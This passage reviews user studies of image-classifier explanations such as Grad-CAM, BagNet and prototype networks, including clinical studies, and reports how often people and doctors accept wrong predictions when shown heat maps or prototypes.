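Even a faithful explanation is little help if the person looking at it draws the wrong conclusion about the network. Researchers study what people conclude by showing them explanations and measuring, for example, whether they notice the network's mistakes or can predict its output for a new photograph.

### Believing wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) gave people the same tasks with Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, so they could compare heat maps with prototypes directly. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies. The main studies used photographs of birds and hid the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

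In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right. Guessing would be right half the time in the first task and a quarter of the time in the second.

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Chose the right species, network correct | Chose the right species, network wrong |
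|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

When two further studies with everyday objects are included, participants believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. The difference between the first two columns matters more than this figure, because someone who ignored the explanations and believed 70% of all predictions would also believe 70% of the wrong ones. The difference is only 3 percentage points for ProtoTree and 5 for Grad-CAM, but 18 for BagNet and almost 20 for ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's explanations therefore gave people some reason to doubt its mistakes, though they still believed more than half of them.

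When a network is wrong, a faithful explanation should make the wrong species look like the network's choice. The 26.4% in the last column, which is about what guessing would give, is therefore not in itself evidence that Grad-CAM failed. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which species the network had chosen. When the network was wrong, participants shown Grad-CAM explanations identified its choice 53.6% of the time. They had learned something about which species the network preferred, but almost nothing about whether it was correct.

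Even an exact map, such as BagNet's, can be hard to read. BagNet picks the species whose map holds the most evidence, so participants only had to find the reddest of four maps to know its answer. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the four maps looked so similar.

For the prototype networks, participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). Kim and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's scores also differ from people's judgments, because they found no significant correlation between the two. This evidence is weaker, since the published significance levels are consistent with a comparison of only ten data points, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

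Participants still liked having explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, such as driving.

### Clear prototypes, doubtful matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, hiding the networks' similarity scores, and using rectangles that can cover more than the matching area. They outlined the area of strongest activation instead, and tested six prototype designs on photographs of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They asked separately whether a prototype marks a relevant and identifiable part of the subject, whether it looks similar to the part of the new photograph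 it matches, and whether people can predict the network's decision from the explanation.

| Design | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Decision predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

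The middle column is the most worrying, because even with the best design people saw a likeness in fewer than half of the matches, although Davoodi and colleagues picked the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. Some of these mismatches may come from outlines in the wrong place, since wide receptive fields affect outlines as much as boxes. Davoodi and colleagues argue that mismatches can also arise because the network only has to place a photograph closer to the right class's prototypes than to the others. They trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven classes, and it was about 88% accurate even though the matches looked very dissimilar.

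The high scores in the last column are less informative than they seem. Each explanation showed the ten most active prototypes, with a number for the species each one supported and a percentage for the strength of the match. Participants could have worked out the answer without the pictures by tallying these numbers, although this is harder for ProtoPool because each of its prototypes supports several species. The test also included only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision, which for ProtoPool was only 12% of bird photographs.

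### Maps or similar photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 people to accept or reject the labels that a ResNet-34 gave to photographs. Everyone saw the network's confidence in its label. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the new one. These photographs work much like prototypes, but the network doesn't use them to classify anything.

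A control group saw heat maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph. These maps look like explanations but contain no information about the classifier.

On ordinary photographs of everyday things, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence scores reached 84.79%, and those who also saw heat maps reached up to 88.77%. However, the control maps also helped, and Nguyen and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of heat map. The maps may have helped people mainly by pointing out the object, which requires no information about the classifier.

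Dog breeds were harder. People shown heat maps did worse than the confidence rule, which was right 81.14% of the time, and only those shown similar photographs beat it, at 82.88%. But in a deliberately difficult mix with two-thirds of the labels wrong, similar photographs lowered accuracy from 61.71% to 57.20%. This may be because explanations made people more willing to accept labels, which improves accuracy only when most labels are right.

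For everyday objects, similar photographs were the best aid even in the difficult mix, with 76.08% accuracy compared with 72.58% for Grad-CAM. The photographs make some errors obvious. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the photographs of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird didn't have. A heat map would usually have highlighted the bird whether the label was right or wrong. Machine learning researchers also did better with similar photographs, with 76.67% accuracy for the six who used them and 68.00% for the five who used Grad-CAM, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

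### Predicting what the network will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people how a classifier behaves. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps, and repeated the whole exercise twice with new photographs. Of the 1,150 people who took part, about 720 passed the screening. The score for each method was

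usefulness = (accuracy after training with maps) / (accuracy after training without maps)

averaged over the three rounds, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped.

In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Grad-CAM scored 1.34, occlusion 1.22 and SmoothGrad 1.20, all significantly better than no maps. In the second, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both scored 1.13 and integrated gradients 1.11, which were also significantly better than no maps. The best method depended on the task, perhaps because a coarse Grad-CAM map can show a background but not the veins of a leaf.

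In the third task, the classifier often confused two species of fox, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed because they showed people where to look but not what to look for, a limitation Rudin had described, and the two species look alike in the highlighted regions. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and the classifier's mistakes about foxes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs.

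### Doctors' accuracy

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They count a positive effect on diagnosis in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it explicitly. This count overstates how useful explanations are, because the comparison is sometimes with doctors who had no AI at all. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons judged 82.5% of brain scans correctly by themselves, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues cite the whole rise as a positive result, but the 0.8-point gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant.

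Other relatively careful studies in the review also found little benefit from maps. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with predictions and coloured maps than with predictions alone. Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In an emergency department, 45 doctors received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during their normal work and didn't change their diagnoses.

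Positive results often come from studies that can't isolate the effect of the explanation. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9%. But the radiologists read every scan first without the map and then with it, so part of the gain could come from the second look. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* has a better comparison, because its 50 dermatologists already had AI support before they saw explanations. However, they too saw the explanations on their second pass through the same images.

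The form of an explanation may matter as much as its content. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* used a version of BagNet to detect eye disease in people with diabetes and marked the strongest evidence with up to 12 small boxes on a retinal image. An ophthalmologist can check each box for signs of disease, which is easier than comparing four nearly identical heat maps of a bird. Three of the six ophthalmologists in the study also co-authored it, so the reported benefit needs independent confirmation.

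Explanations in words have helped people without medical training classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, randomly assigned 4,302 people to do this task with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Because the task involved reading text, the result may not carry over to saliency maps of images.

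### Doctors' reliance on wrong advice

An aid can raise doctors' average accuracy and still make them more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested this explicitly. Explanations reduced the problem in two studies, worsened it in two, had no effect in one and had mixed effects in the last. In the study with mixed effects, prototypes and scores for medical concepts made six clinicians more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. The neurosurgeons' results suggest the same risk, since 31% of the changes they made after seeing the maps were wrong.

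In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps didn't make them rely less on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to a convincing heat map rather than how well any saliency method works.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* shows how an average can hide a large drop in one reader's accuracy. Three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around the abnormalities that the AI had found. When the AI was right, the boxes raised all three readers' accuracy, from 63.5–82.3% to 83.3–99.0%. When the AI missed the abnormality, two of them still did somewhat better with the display on, but the third, who had reached 99.0% when the AI was right, fell from 66.7% to 16.7%. The boxes weren't saliency maps, and the percentages suggest that the AI missed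 the abnormality in only about a dozen cases.

Both studies that found improvements used explanations designed to prevent blind acceptance. One gave 10 clinicians evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, which raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think such comparisons work because doctors have to weigh alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlight. This is plausible and fits the results for similar photographs of everyday objects, but two small studies can't establish it.

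### Why people accept wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for existing beliefs. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that researchers can show the same bias when they trust a saliency method because its maps highlight the object.

The agreement task alone doesn't show that explanations cause this bias, because every participant saw explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't include a group without them because the species names were hidden, so that group would have had nothing to judge. With the names hidden, most participants also can't have started with an opinion about the bird. Any prior belief must have been about the network, for example that it was usually right.

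People who trust the machine could give the same answers without any explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on this automation bias. They gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and told them the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

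Nguyen and colleagues made the comparison that HIVE lacks, between people who saw explanations and people who saw only confidence scores. Those who saw explanations generally accepted more labels, except for the control group shown maps of eye-catching objects, who rejected more. So explanations can add to people's existing trust, but not every heat map does. The experiment doesn't show whether people were confirming a belief or treating the explanation as new evidence for the label.

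Task difficulty explains only part of the pattern. People without expert knowledge did worse with dog breeds than with everyday objects. But in HIVE, people believed BagNet's correct predictions about birds much more often than its wrong ones, while for everyday objects, which should be easier, the difference was less than 2 percentage points.

Poor presentation is another possible cause. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons were less satisfied with saliency maps than with any other kind of explanation. One complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Clinicians in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* didn't seem to distinguish saliency maps from scores for regions of the face, and used the terms interchangeably. As Elisha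 and colleagues argue, users may also misread a map if they aren't told which classes it compares.

An experiment's setup can distort its results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students read X-rays one image at a time on their personal devices and were less accurate than the researchers had expected. Doctors with proper screens might use the same feedback better.

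### What users' performance reveals about faithfulness

The study by Nguyen and colleagues supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an unfaithful explanation can still improve decisions, because its control maps helped people. Nor does poor performance by people using an explanation prove that the explanation is unfaithful. BagNet's maps are exact, but people couldn't reliably tell from them which species the network had predicted.

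Colin and colleagues' design comes closer to testing faithfulness because people had to predict the classifier's behaviour rather than the correct label. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the photographs regardless of the classifier. For huskies and wolves, these maps scored 0.95 and Grad-CAM's scored 1.34. This is good evidence that the Grad-CAM maps contained information about what the classifier used. But participants only needed to learn that the background mattered, so the result doesn't show that the finer details of the maps were correct.

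Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. They conclude that pursuing faithfulness too hard may make explanations less useful, but the data don't quite support this because deletion scores are an imperfect measure of faithfulness. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, scores for how well a map locates the object were also only weakly related to people's accuracy, with correlations from −0.12 to 0.22. Developers who want to know whether a map will help users therefore have to test it with them, and should give some of them equally convincing maps unrelated to the classifier for comparison.
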